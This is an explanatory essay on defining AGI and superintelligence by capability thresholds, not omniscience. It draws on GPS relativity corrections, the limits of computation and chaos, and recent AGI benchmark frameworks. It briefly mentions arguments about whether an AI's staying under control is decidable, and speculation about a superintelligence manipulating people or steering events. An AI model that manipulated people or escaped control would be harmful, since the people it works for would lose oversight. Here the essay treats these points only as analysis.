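# Defining AGI and superintelligence by capability thresholds rather than complete knowledge

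## Three claims about approximate understanding

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive domains, whereas a chess program exceeds them in only one. Both terms are defined by a capability threshold, so a system qualifies by reaching a stated level of performance on a stated range of tasks. People who say a system can qualify despite gaps and mistakes in its picture of the world, provided the picture is good enough for the tasks, may be making any of three different claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

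### Knowledge, understanding and capability

Knowing means holding truths, which a person can acquire one at a time and with little effort. Someone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) points out.

Understanding is a grasp of how truths are connected, along with the ability to use that grasp. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who, by contrast, memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows almost nothing, so understanding seems to require at least some knowledge. Philosophers disagree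 about how much of what a person believes about a subject can be false before they no longer understand it.

Capability means getting results by whatever method, so results are a poor guide to understanding. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls it a logical fallacy to infer the method from the success. One of his examples is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. One program could try every arrangement and report that they cannot. Another could reach the same answer from the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners share a colour. Nobody could tell the programs apart by their answers on this board, but on a much larger one the colour argument would work at once, while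 the search would have to start again.

Complete knowledge of a subject means knowing every truth about it and how those truths connect. Complete knowledge of the whole world is omniscience. Approximate understanding is incomplete or partly false but accurate enough for some range of uses.

### The claims

1. Definition: AGI and superintelligence can be defined without requiring complete knowledge.
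2. Sufficiency: approximate understanding is enough to reach the stated capability.
3. Equivalence: approximate understanding does the same job as full understanding.

The definition claim is about words, so anyone can check it by reading definitions, and it would stay true if nobody ever built an AGI. Sufficiency is about what a system can achieve with imperfect understanding, so it could be false even if the definitions are sensible. Equivalence is the stronger claim that the system's work would be no different if it understood the subject fully.

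A little notation shows how sufficiency and equivalence differ. Let T be a set of tasks, e(t) the error a system makes on task t, and ε(t) the tolerance, meaning the largest error that the task allows. The system's understanding is functionally adequate for T if

e(t) ≤ ε(t) for every t in T.

A threshold that asks for most tasks relaxes the word "every". Functional equivalence is a relation between two systems, A and B. They are equivalent over a range of inputs X, within a tolerance δ, if

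|A(x) − B(x)| ≤ δ for every x in X.

A system's adequacy depends on whether it meets a set standard, and its equivalence on how it compares with another system. Two systems can both be adequate without being equivalent, just as two surveyors can each be within one metre of the true value while their answers are two metres apart.

### An engineer with a false theory

Newtonian mechanics is strictly false. It assumes that time passes at the same rate everywhere, whereas in Einstein's theories of relativity, which replaced it, the rate depends on speed and gravity. Engineers still use Newtonian mechanics. Suppose an engineer who has never heard of relativity takes on two jobs.

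Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for designing a railway bridge, for example. According to *Secret Clocks*, Kaiser's (2026) history of relativity in satellite navigation, relativity changes the rate of a clock on a train moving at 100 kilometres per hour by only 4.3 parts in 10^15. Newton's value for the train's momentum is wrong by the same fraction. In the weight of a 1,000-tonne train, an equivalent error would be about four millionths of a gram. Engineers don't know the strength of a girder or the weight of the passengers nearly that precisely, and even a small safety margin is far larger than the error.

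The other job is to synchronise the clocks aboard the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time on its atomic clock, and a receiver on the ground uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so small errors in time become large errors in distance. Each clock's rate changes in orbit, although the engineer who set it correctly on the ground expects it to stay the same. The satellite's speed, about 4 kilometres per second, makes the clock lose about 7 microseconds (millionths of a second) a day against a clock at sea level. The weaker gravity at its altitude of some 20,000 kilometres makes the clock gain about 45 microseconds a day.

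The net gain is therefore about 38 microseconds a day, according to both GPS World's *Inside the box* and course notes from Ohio State University. *Relativity and the Global Positioning System* (Ashby, 2002) gives a more precise value of 4.4645 parts in ten billion, or 38.6 microseconds a day. Before the first GPS satellite went up in 1977, the engineers knew that its clock would need an offset but were unsure of the size and even the sign, so they built in an adjustment wide enough for every possibility. They then ran the clock in orbit for three weeks and measured a shift of 4.425 parts in ten billion, within 1 percent of the calculated value.

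How much a drift of 38 microseconds a day matters depends on what the clock is for. According to Ashby, navigating to within a metre requires the satellite clocks to agree to within about 4 nanoseconds, and a single uncorrected clock among corrected ones would drift that far in nine seconds. People who take the time of day from GPS expect it to be right to within 100 nanoseconds, according to GPS World, and the drift exceeds that in under four minutes.

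Position is a stranger case. Ashby and Kaiser both write that ignoring relativity would throw positions off by more than 11 kilometres in a day, which is what a day's drift comes to when multiplied by the speed of light. GPS World disputes this, and the algebra is on its side, at least for an idealised set of satellites. A receiver has only a cheap clock of its own, so it treats the time as a fourth unknown beside its three coordinates and solves four equations at once:

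|r − rᵢ| = c(t − tᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4.

Here r is the receiver's position, t is the time of reception, rᵢ and tᵢ are the position of satellite i and the time at which it sent its signal, and c is the speed of light. If all four sending times contain the same error, the equations still hold when t shifts by that error and r stays the same. A clock drift shared by all the satellites therefore makes the computed time wrong without affecting the computed position.

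Real satellites do not share all of it. Their orbits are slightly elliptical, so each clock runs ahead or behind by its own changing amount, up to 45 nanoseconds for a typical departure from a circle. Errors that differ between satellites do not cancel, and GPS World converts this one into a range error of about 15 metres. That would matter a great deal to a pilot landing in fog, but not to a ship's crew in mid-ocean. The US Navy's earlier Transit system, which Kaiser also describes, placed ships only to within about 400 metres, and the owners of the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 still paid $65,000 for a receiver.

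Whether a theory is good enough depends on the task and the tolerance for error. The engineer's theory is equally false in every case, but it is accurate enough for the bridge and far too inaccurate for telling the time by satellite. It may or may not be accurate enough for finding a position, depending on how precise the user needs to be.

An engineer who learns relativity still works with approximations. Ashby and Nelson (2009) explain in *The global positioning system, relativity, and extraterrestrial navigation* that GPS keeps only the leading relativistic terms and neglects the pull of the Sun and Moon on the clocks. It also leaves out an effect of the Earth's flattened shape that shifts a satellite clock by up to 24 trillionths of a second and adds almost a centimetre of navigation error. A surveyor working to the nearest centimetre might notice that error, but someone navigating to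 the nearest metre would not. Ashby also found that the early specifications had mistakenly omitted a small contribution from the Earth's rotation, worth about 100 nanoseconds a day, and eight years passed before anyone changed them.

### How the claims come apart

The same clocks show that the definition claim can hold while sufficiency fails. Suppose a satellite clock must stay within 100 nanoseconds of ground time for a whole day without help from the ground. That standard doesn't mention relativity or any other knowledge, but the Newtonian engineer still misses it by a factor of almost 400. Similarly, an AGI threshold could leave out any requirement for complete knowledge but include some tasks that only a system with nearly perfect understanding could do.

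Sufficiency can hold while equivalence fails. Imagine a technician who knows no relativity but has an adjustable clock like the 1977 one. She measures its drift for three weeks and turns the dial until the drift is gone. Her clock now keeps time as well as a physicist's would, so she has met the standard with hardly any understanding of why the clock ran fast. But she doesn't know the right setting for a different orbit. About 3,000 kilometres above the ground, the effects of speed and gravity cancel, and the right offset is zero. For a satellite that keeps pace with the rotation of Mars, Ashby and Nelson calculate an offset of about 1.06 parts in ten billion. The physicist can work out both settings before launch, while the technician has to send up another clock and measure its drift.

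Something a little like this happened to GPS. When operators moved satellites between their assigned slots and parking orbits, the clock frequencies jumped, which Ashby and Nelson call mysterious. The explanation, found in about 2000, was that changing the size of an orbit by 20 kilometres shifts the frequency by a few parts in 10^13. The correction had worked well for satellites that stayed in their assigned slots.

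Equivalence does hold for some inputs. For the railway bridge, the Newtonian and relativistic answers first differ around the fifteenth digit, and no instrument on the site could detect the difference. But anyone who claims equivalence has to specify the range of inputs, just as anyone who claims sufficiency has to name the tasks. Without a range, the claim is that approximate understanding will do whatever full understanding does, and the Newtonian engineer is already a counterexample.

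### Where the disagreement lies

Few researchers have defined AGI by complete knowledge, so the definition claim is the least disputed of the three. People still disagree about how to define AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a family of related concepts, with no single threshold. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* traces the term from the researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise it in the early 2000s, to companies such as OpenAI. None of the definitions it quotes requires a system to know everything. Goertzel's requires the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about at its creation, which would make little sense as a requirement for a system that already knew everything.

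A definition that does count knowledge can still set a modest bar. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), general knowledge makes up 10 percent of the score and means the sort of thing most well-educated people have come across. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) defines AGI as a system capable of creating and improving explanatory knowledge without bound. This definition requires growth, and knowledge that can still improve is not complete. For superintelligence, Roitblat quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, whose "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 must "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The cleverest man is so far from omniscient that a machine could far surpass him and still fall well short of knowing everything.

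The serious disagreements begin with sufficiency. Roitblat accepts a definition of general intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve, and he does not require machines to solve them as people do, but he denies that current methods can cover that range. He argues that people choose the problem, build the architecture, supply the training data and set the goal, while the machine only adjusts its parameters. He concludes that such a machine would fail on a problem that needs a new insight and has no published answer. This is a claim about capability, so results can overturn it. He made it in February 2025 about the models of that time and those he could foresee, so later systems need to be tested separately.

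Results do not easily settle equivalence, because the parties disagree about what the results would have to show. A functionalist, who identifies understanding with the role it plays in what a system does, will see no further question once two systems behave alike across a wide enough range. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning*, by contrast, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system creates explanations, while competence can come from absorbing explanations that others created. By these definitions, many modern AI systems combine high competence with low intelligence. The paper presents the definitions as proposed conventions, so they cannot refute someone who uses the words differently. The distinction still matters in practice, because a system that has only absorbed its explanations may be in the technician's position, with a setting that works until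 the orbit changes.

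## Why complete knowledge fails as a standard

A definition that required complete knowledge would apply to nothing, because no physical system could meet it. This is a reason to accept a lower standard, even though some may object that it is too low, especially for superintelligence.

### Laplace's ideal mind

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the most famous description of complete knowledge. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the situation of every object, and could analyse it all. For this mind, later named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023) quote the passage in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, at the start of an investigation for the research group AI Impacts. They think something like it underlies the common assumption that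 a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

Laplace described the demon in an essay on probability. People need probability because they lack the demon's knowledge, and Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence. The demon needs exact data and the power to analyse them. It also needs somewhere to calculate without affecting the result, a requirement Laplace did not mention.

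### Limits from logic

Unlimited power of analysis is a problematic standard even in arithmetic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms and rules covers basic arithmetic, and a machine could list its theorems, then the system can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. A reasoner who relies on one such system will therefore miss some truths. Adding the missing statements as axioms produces a larger system that also has gaps.

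Alan Turing found a related limit in 1936. No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that applies H to D's own text and does the opposite. D would run forever if H's verdict was "stops" and stop if the verdict was "runs forever", so H would be wrong about D either way.

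Greater intelligence would probably not help, because an intelligent machine is a physical device. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that a quantum computer could simulate any physical process and that an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though it might need exponentially longer. If so, no machine can compute anything that Turing's idealised computer cannot. Nobody can prove this claim, known as the physical Church–Turing thesis, because it is about nature, but Fox holds it with high confidence.

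These theorems are narrower than people often assume. Turing's rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program will stop, but some cases are easy, such as a program that counts to ten. It also assumes unlimited memory. If a real computer takes no further input, an observer could in principle wait until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it was in a loop. The wait could be long, since even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. Fox also disputes a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general method can decide whether a machine will stay under control. Their argument draws on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other properties of what programs compute. Fox finds that the theorem does not automatically apply to traits of machines, such as being intelligent, contained or moral.

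Gödel's theorem also does not show that human minds are superior to machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that it does, because a person can see that the statement a formal system cannot prove is true. Most scholars reject this argument. The statement is certain to be true only if the system is consistent, and people cannot be sure that a complicated system is consistent, especially one that matched their own reasoning.

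Many gaps in knowledge don't involve unprovable statements. A reasoner with complete knowledge would know everything that follows from what it knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. The product determines the primes, but she may have no practical way of finding them. Standard formal models of knowledge still count her as knowing the primes, which Wolpert calls absurd. A faster computer would recover larger primes from their product, but someone could always choose even larger ones.

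### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Laplace's demon seems to watch the universe from outside, but a real predictor is part of the universe, and *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that this alone makes complete prediction impossible.

His proof concerns an abstract "inference device", which can stand for anything that predicts, observes or remembers. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on U. For a history u, X(u) describes the device's setup, including the question it must answer, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every question of the form "Does Γ equal γ?", some setup leads to the right answer in every history that contains it.

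No device can infer its own answer. One of the questions about Y is "Is your answer no?", and answering it correctly would require

Y = −Y,

which is impossible when Y is either +1 or −1. A yes would be false, and so would a no. Every device therefore has at least one question about the world that it cannot reliably answer.

Wolpert turns this into a question about physics. Suppose a computer in a universe with deterministic laws displays a yes-or-no prediction at noon. Each possible noon state in which the display shows "yes" leads to an evening state. Let S be the set of those evening states, and suppose the computer is asked whether the actual evening state will lie outside S. If it displays "yes", the evening state will be in S, so the prediction is false. If it displays "no", the evening state will be outside S (assuming that different states never merge, as in classical mechanics),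 so the prediction is false again. More computing time would not help. Even a programmer who wrote the answer into the program beforehand could not guarantee a correct prediction, because the display is part of the state that the question is about.

Two predictors cannot both be infallible about each other, either. Suppose that no setup of predictor A prevents any setup of predictor B. If A can infer B, some setup of A makes its answer always match B's. If B can also infer A, some setup of B makes its answer always the opposite of A's. With both setups in place, the two answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. Two independent superintelligences would face the same problem.

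Wolpert's results would hold even in a finite universe with no chaos and no quantum effects, and for computers more powerful than Turing's. But they rule out very little. In the same mathematics, for any single quantity there is some device that infers it. Wolpert notes that the limits are often irrelevant because people usually care about a particular set of questions, not every possible one. His proof that no device inside the world can know everything does not rule out a device that fails only on questions nobody would ask.

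### Chaos

Chaos gets in the way of questions that people do ask. A system is chaotic if small differences between its starting states grow exponentially. If δ₀ is the error in the first measurement, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ is the rate of growth. Let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster can accept. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecaster's horizon, the time after which the prediction is no longer good enough:

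T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The initial error appears only inside a logarithm, so better measurements extend the forecast horizon only slightly. Suppose a system's errors double every day, so that λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. A forecaster who needs the temperature to within one degree and starts with an error of a thousandth of a degree has a horizon of about 10 days. Instruments a million times more precise would add ln(1,000,000)/ln 2, or about 20 days. To forecast a year ahead, she would need to start with an error of about 10^−110 degrees. For comparison, Heninger and Johnson give nine significant digits for the magnetic moment of the electron, one of the most precise measurements in physics.

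Real weather forecasts have a similar limit. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about 10 days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments and programs can remove some of the error, but quantum mechanics limits how far it can be reduced, and chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects visible motion. Heninger and Johnson conclude that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. They assume a superintelligence with as much memory and computing power as the laws of physics allow, so the same limits would apply to any weaker system.

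Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on 14 July next year can still give the usual rainfall for the month. Heninger and Johnson add that in messier systems even the statistics may change unpredictably. More speculatively, they suggest that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but describe the questions about the whole brain as at least partly unsolved.

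### Acting without a forecast

Critics of the investigation replied that intelligence is for getting results, and that prediction is only one way to get them. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can keep it in the parts of the table where she can control it. If an agent measures the imaginary system once a day and nudges it back on course, the error has only a day to grow, so the agent never has to correct much more than twice its measuring error. The sensitivity that makes long forecasts unreliable even helps the agent, because a small nudge now has a large effect later. An agent can also prepare for whatever happens, as people do when they build a house to withstand any likely weather.

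Steering a system still takes some knowledge. The agent in the example needs a good one-day forecast, and it has to keep measuring and nudging the system because the errors start to grow again as soon as it stops. It may also face people or machines that are steering the system towards a different outcome. A superintelligence could therefore greatly influence events it could not forecast in detail, but only where it could keep watching and acting.

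Even where success depends on forecasting, people may be far from the limit of what is possible. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses the researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that limits on prediction fundamentally limit intelligent decisions. The paper accepts that these limits are real but finds that they set no meaningful upper bound on AI in practice. As evidence, it cites a forecasting tournament on political events, in which the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. This shows that it was possible to forecast better than the typical participant, but not how much better than the best participants a forecaster could be. The paper also cites poker, where nobody can know the next card but the better player is still more likely to win.

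The ceiling does matter for tasks that people already do about as well as possible. Adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be far better at it. If a definition of superintelligence required a wide margin over humans at every task, it would apply to nothing, just like one that required omniscience.

### How much knowledge AI researchers asked for

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued that people rarely look for the best option, because they lack the information and time to compare every option. They decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level, which Simon called satisficing. A chess player, for example, can't follow every line to the end of the game, so she plays a move that looks strong enough. Her standard has the same form as functional adequacy, e(t) ≤ ε(t), since she accepts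 any error within a tolerance. Satisficing doesn't determine where the level should be, and a player who sets it too low will accept a bad move.

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, tried to estimate how much knowledge is enough. They believed that a program performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, and they described three thresholds it crosses as a programmer adds more. Below the "well-formedness" threshold, the program doesn't know enough even to state the problem. Above it, each addition improves performance more than the last, until the program reaches the "competence" threshold and is as good as a typical practitioner. Further knowledge mostly helps with rare cases. Once the program can handle nearly all of those, it has reached the "total expert" threshold, and additions help even less. Many practical tasks needed only 50 to 1,000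 if-then rules for competence, and about as many again to get most of the way to expertise.

Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules, shows how a modest amount of knowledge, far short of all of chemistry, can be enough. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 possible structures. Knowledge of chemical bonds, mass spectra and basic chemistry reduced the number to 1,074,648, and adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data reduced it to one.

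Programs like Dendral failed badly outside their specialities. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that examines an old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. They proposed writing in a huge store of common sense by hand. They thought that fewer than a million "frames", each describing one concept, would be enough, because that was "about all that people know". One estimate, from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, was 800,000, assuming that people form four new long-term memories an hour over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the work to take about 200 person-years and $50 million, spread over a decade. They expected the program to then learn faster by reading and eventually do its own research.

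Lenat's project, Cyc, grew far beyond a million entries without setting off the rapid learning that he and Feigenbaum had expected. Language models later picked up broad knowledge by training on text, although the two men had thought a program could not get to that stage by learning. This counts against writing the knowledge in by hand, though it leaves open their more general idea that broad competence needs a large but finite stock of knowledge.

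The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith objected in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad intuitions about knowledge to a detailed plan, without working out how stored symbols come to mean anything. Readers can understand an encyclopaedia because they live in the world it describes and have their own uses for it. Smith thought intelligence requires taking part in the world in this way. If he is right, nobody can set a threshold for intelligence by counting facts, because even an encyclopaedia containing every truth would understand nothing.

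The AI researcher Pei Wang went further and made incomplete knowledge part of the definition of intelligence. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) quotes his definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Resources are things like memory and time, and "insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited memory, but enough for every sum it accepts, whereas a system with insufficient resources keeps meeting problems that need more than it has. By this definition Laplace's demon is not intelligent, because it already knows everything and never has to adapt.

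Xu acknowledges that many researchers object to Wang's definition. Xu's own definition of intelligence requires only limited resources, so that ordinary machine learning systems count as intelligent. For general intelligence, Xu also requires an open environment, where problems have no fixed boundary and the future may break the patterns of the past. Anyone with limited resources in such an environment will have insufficient knowledge, so Xu's definition of general intelligence ends up close to Wang's. Xu accepts that a typical machine learning system shows intelligence while it is training but none when people later test it, which would seem odd to someone who judges a system by its results. Neither definition will change the mind of someone who thinks of the demon as the most intelligent mind imaginable, but both describe a condition that real reasoners are in.

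### What the limits leave open

Complete knowledge may still be useful as an ideal. Engineers compare heat engines with a theoretical maximum efficiency that no real engine reaches, and some philosophers treat ideal understanding in a similar way. AI theorists have an ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer could run. But the best that any physical reasoner could do is often a fairer practical standard. If 10 days is the furthest ahead that anyone could forecast, a forecaster who manages nine is doing very well, even though her knowledge is far from complete.

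The limits on knowledge show only that ignorance of something does not by itself disqualify a system. They don't show that a system understands enough just because nobody's understanding is complete. If weather can be forecast 10 days ahead, a forecaster who manages only two can't blame chaos for the other eight. Even a perfect 10-day forecast is not enough for a captain who has to plan a 30-day voyage, although nobody could give her a longer one.

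## How a threshold for AGI is built

Since nobody can require an AGI to know everything, anyone who defines the term has to set a lower threshold. This takes several decisions, like those involved in designing a driving test. Examiners decide what to measure, such as driving on real roads. They decide whom a learner should match, such as an ordinary safe driver rather than a racing driver, and how many faults to forgive. They need a rule for combining faults, because several minor ones may be acceptable while one dangerous one is not. They also decide what help to allow, such as letting the learner wear glasses but not letting the instructor brake.

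A threshold for AGI needs the same settings. If a system's scores in n areas are s₁, …, sₙ, it qualifies when

F(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ c,

where F is the rule for combining the scores and c is the cut-off. The formula is empty until someone specifies the areas, the people who serve as the comparison, and the tools and supervision the system may have.

Many definitions leave some of this out. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort. Such details can change forecasts a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires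 businesses to put the machines to work. Even within one definition, the phrasing of the question moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

### Work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention knowledge or understanding, so whether a system qualifies depends on its autonomy and how well it does the work, not on how it thinks.

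The definition still indirectly requires a lot of knowledge. No person can do most jobs, so a system that outperformed accountants, lawyers and nurses at their jobs would have to know more than any one human does. In each job, though, it would need to know only enough to outperform the people who do that job with incomplete and partly mistaken knowledge.

"Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If four of an economy's ten occupations employ 80 percent of its workers, a system that outperforms people only in the other six covers most occupations but only a fifth of the work. The list of economically valuable work also needs a fixed date, because a machine that does a job cheaply will lower the price of that job. Physical work such as plumbing is economically valuable too, so a system without a body could fall short however well it reasons.

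*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses a definition similar to OpenAI's, with two differences. A system only has to perform most economically valuable work as well as people do, and it doesn't have to pursue goals autonomously. A system that worked as well as people but needed a manager to assign every task could meet this definition but not OpenAI's.

### Cognitive abilities

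Researchers who want to test a mind apart from its usefulness to an employer usually measure cognitive abilities. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale that separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI". According to Aguilera Briones, "Competent AGI" matches most earlier uses of the term AGI.

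*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. If both frameworks tested translation into Welsh, the median skilled adult in *Levels of AGI* would be a working translator, while the median adult in the newer sample would probably know no Welsh. Both could set the cut-off at the 50th percentile and still require very different levels of knowledge.

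The newer framework mostly avoids such specialised skills. It covers ten "faculties":

- perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning;
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and movement;
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between approaches;
- problem solving and social cognition, which both combine several of the other faculties.

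Knowledge of the world is only one part of memory. Testers would give people and the AI system the same tasks, instructions and access to external tools, then work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

Burnell and colleagues report the result as a profile of ten percentiles, with no single score or AGI threshold. They expect a system below the human median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. Nobody can yet produce a complete profile, because good tests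 exist for some abilities but there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind therefore launched a public competition to build the missing tests, which Burnell and Kelly announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (March 2026).

*A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, gives AI systems a single score out of 100. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The score covers ten domains taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow the same model. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

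| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the knowledge questions are ordinary, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, but a few are harder, such as the role of Iran's Guardian Council. GPT-4 already had 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge in 2023, when its total was only 27, so general knowledge accounted for just 2 of the 73 points it lacked. The definition also gives only 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, meaning confident inventions. Both models scored zero on this, and a system that often made things up could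 in principle still score 96.

A full score is a stricter standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a college degree. Many people with degrees would presumably score below 100.

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so people can grade a system themselves using the best tests available. This means developers can't train a model on a fixed list of answers, but two graders may give the same system different total scores. As of August 2026, the paper's website listed no score later than GPT-5's 57 percent.

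### Learning

One chess program may need a thousand practice games to reach a given strength, while another needs a hundred million. A test of attained ability would rate them equally. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the quicker learner is more intelligent. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. He thought skill alone was poor evidence of intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill at a particular task by adding training data.

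This definition requires very little knowledge. In the original ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the basic ideas that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Learning has a smaller role in broader tests. In Burnell and colleagues' framework, learning is one of ten faculties. In *A Definition of AGI*, long-term memory storage covers the ability to keep learning new information, and working out unstated rules from feedback is worth just one point.

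Learning efficiency has no natural cut-off, so Chollet's approach still needs a comparison with humans to set a threshold. The approach also measures how efficiently a system learns rather than what it can already do. A patient would choose an experienced surgeon over a brilliant first-year student, even if the student learns faster.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025), which draws on the physicist David Deutsch, proposes a definition that also concerns learning. It defines AGI by the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge. Thomas argues that a definition of general intelligence shouldn't mention present-day human tasks, because prehistoric people had general intelligence. They would have done badly on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, losing most of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. This is a good objection to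 using such a test to measure general intelligence in every age, but a weaker one to using it to test whether a machine can do what educated people do today.

Thomas does not require a general intelligence to start with any particular knowledge. A pocket calculator contains knowledge of arithmetic but never learns from a mistake, so it has no general intelligence. Thomas considers language models similar because training adjusts their parameters within a range that engineers fixed in the design, and once training ends, the models' errors typically leave the parameters unchanged. On this view, a system that could only choose among options its designers had built in would never correct some of its errors. A critic could reply that a fixed design may still allow a vast range of ideas, as the human brain's does.

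Testing is a bigger difficulty, because "unbounded" means limited only by the laws of physics, and nobody can observe a system creating knowledge without limit. Thomas accepts that no test can be definitive and suggests combining several, chosen to fit a theory of how the particular system works. Thomas's definition also has no intermediate levels. Any two AGIs could in principle recreate each other's explanatory knowledge, just as any two general-purpose computers can run each other's programs, although one might take much longer. The definition therefore describes a kind of system, and anyone who wants a threshold still has to decide what evidence is enough to show that a system is of that kind.

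### Tools and supervision

Two of the frameworks disagree about whether a system may use workarounds for its weaknesses, much as examiners could reasonably disagree about letting someone with a poor memory use a notebook in a memory test. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of covering up a weakness with a strength or an outside tool. For example, a language model that can't store new memories may reread a long record of earlier work each time it continues, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up with a search engine. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of general ability. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

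Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, its parts may be hard to separate, and a model without its tools may perform quite differently from the product people use. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

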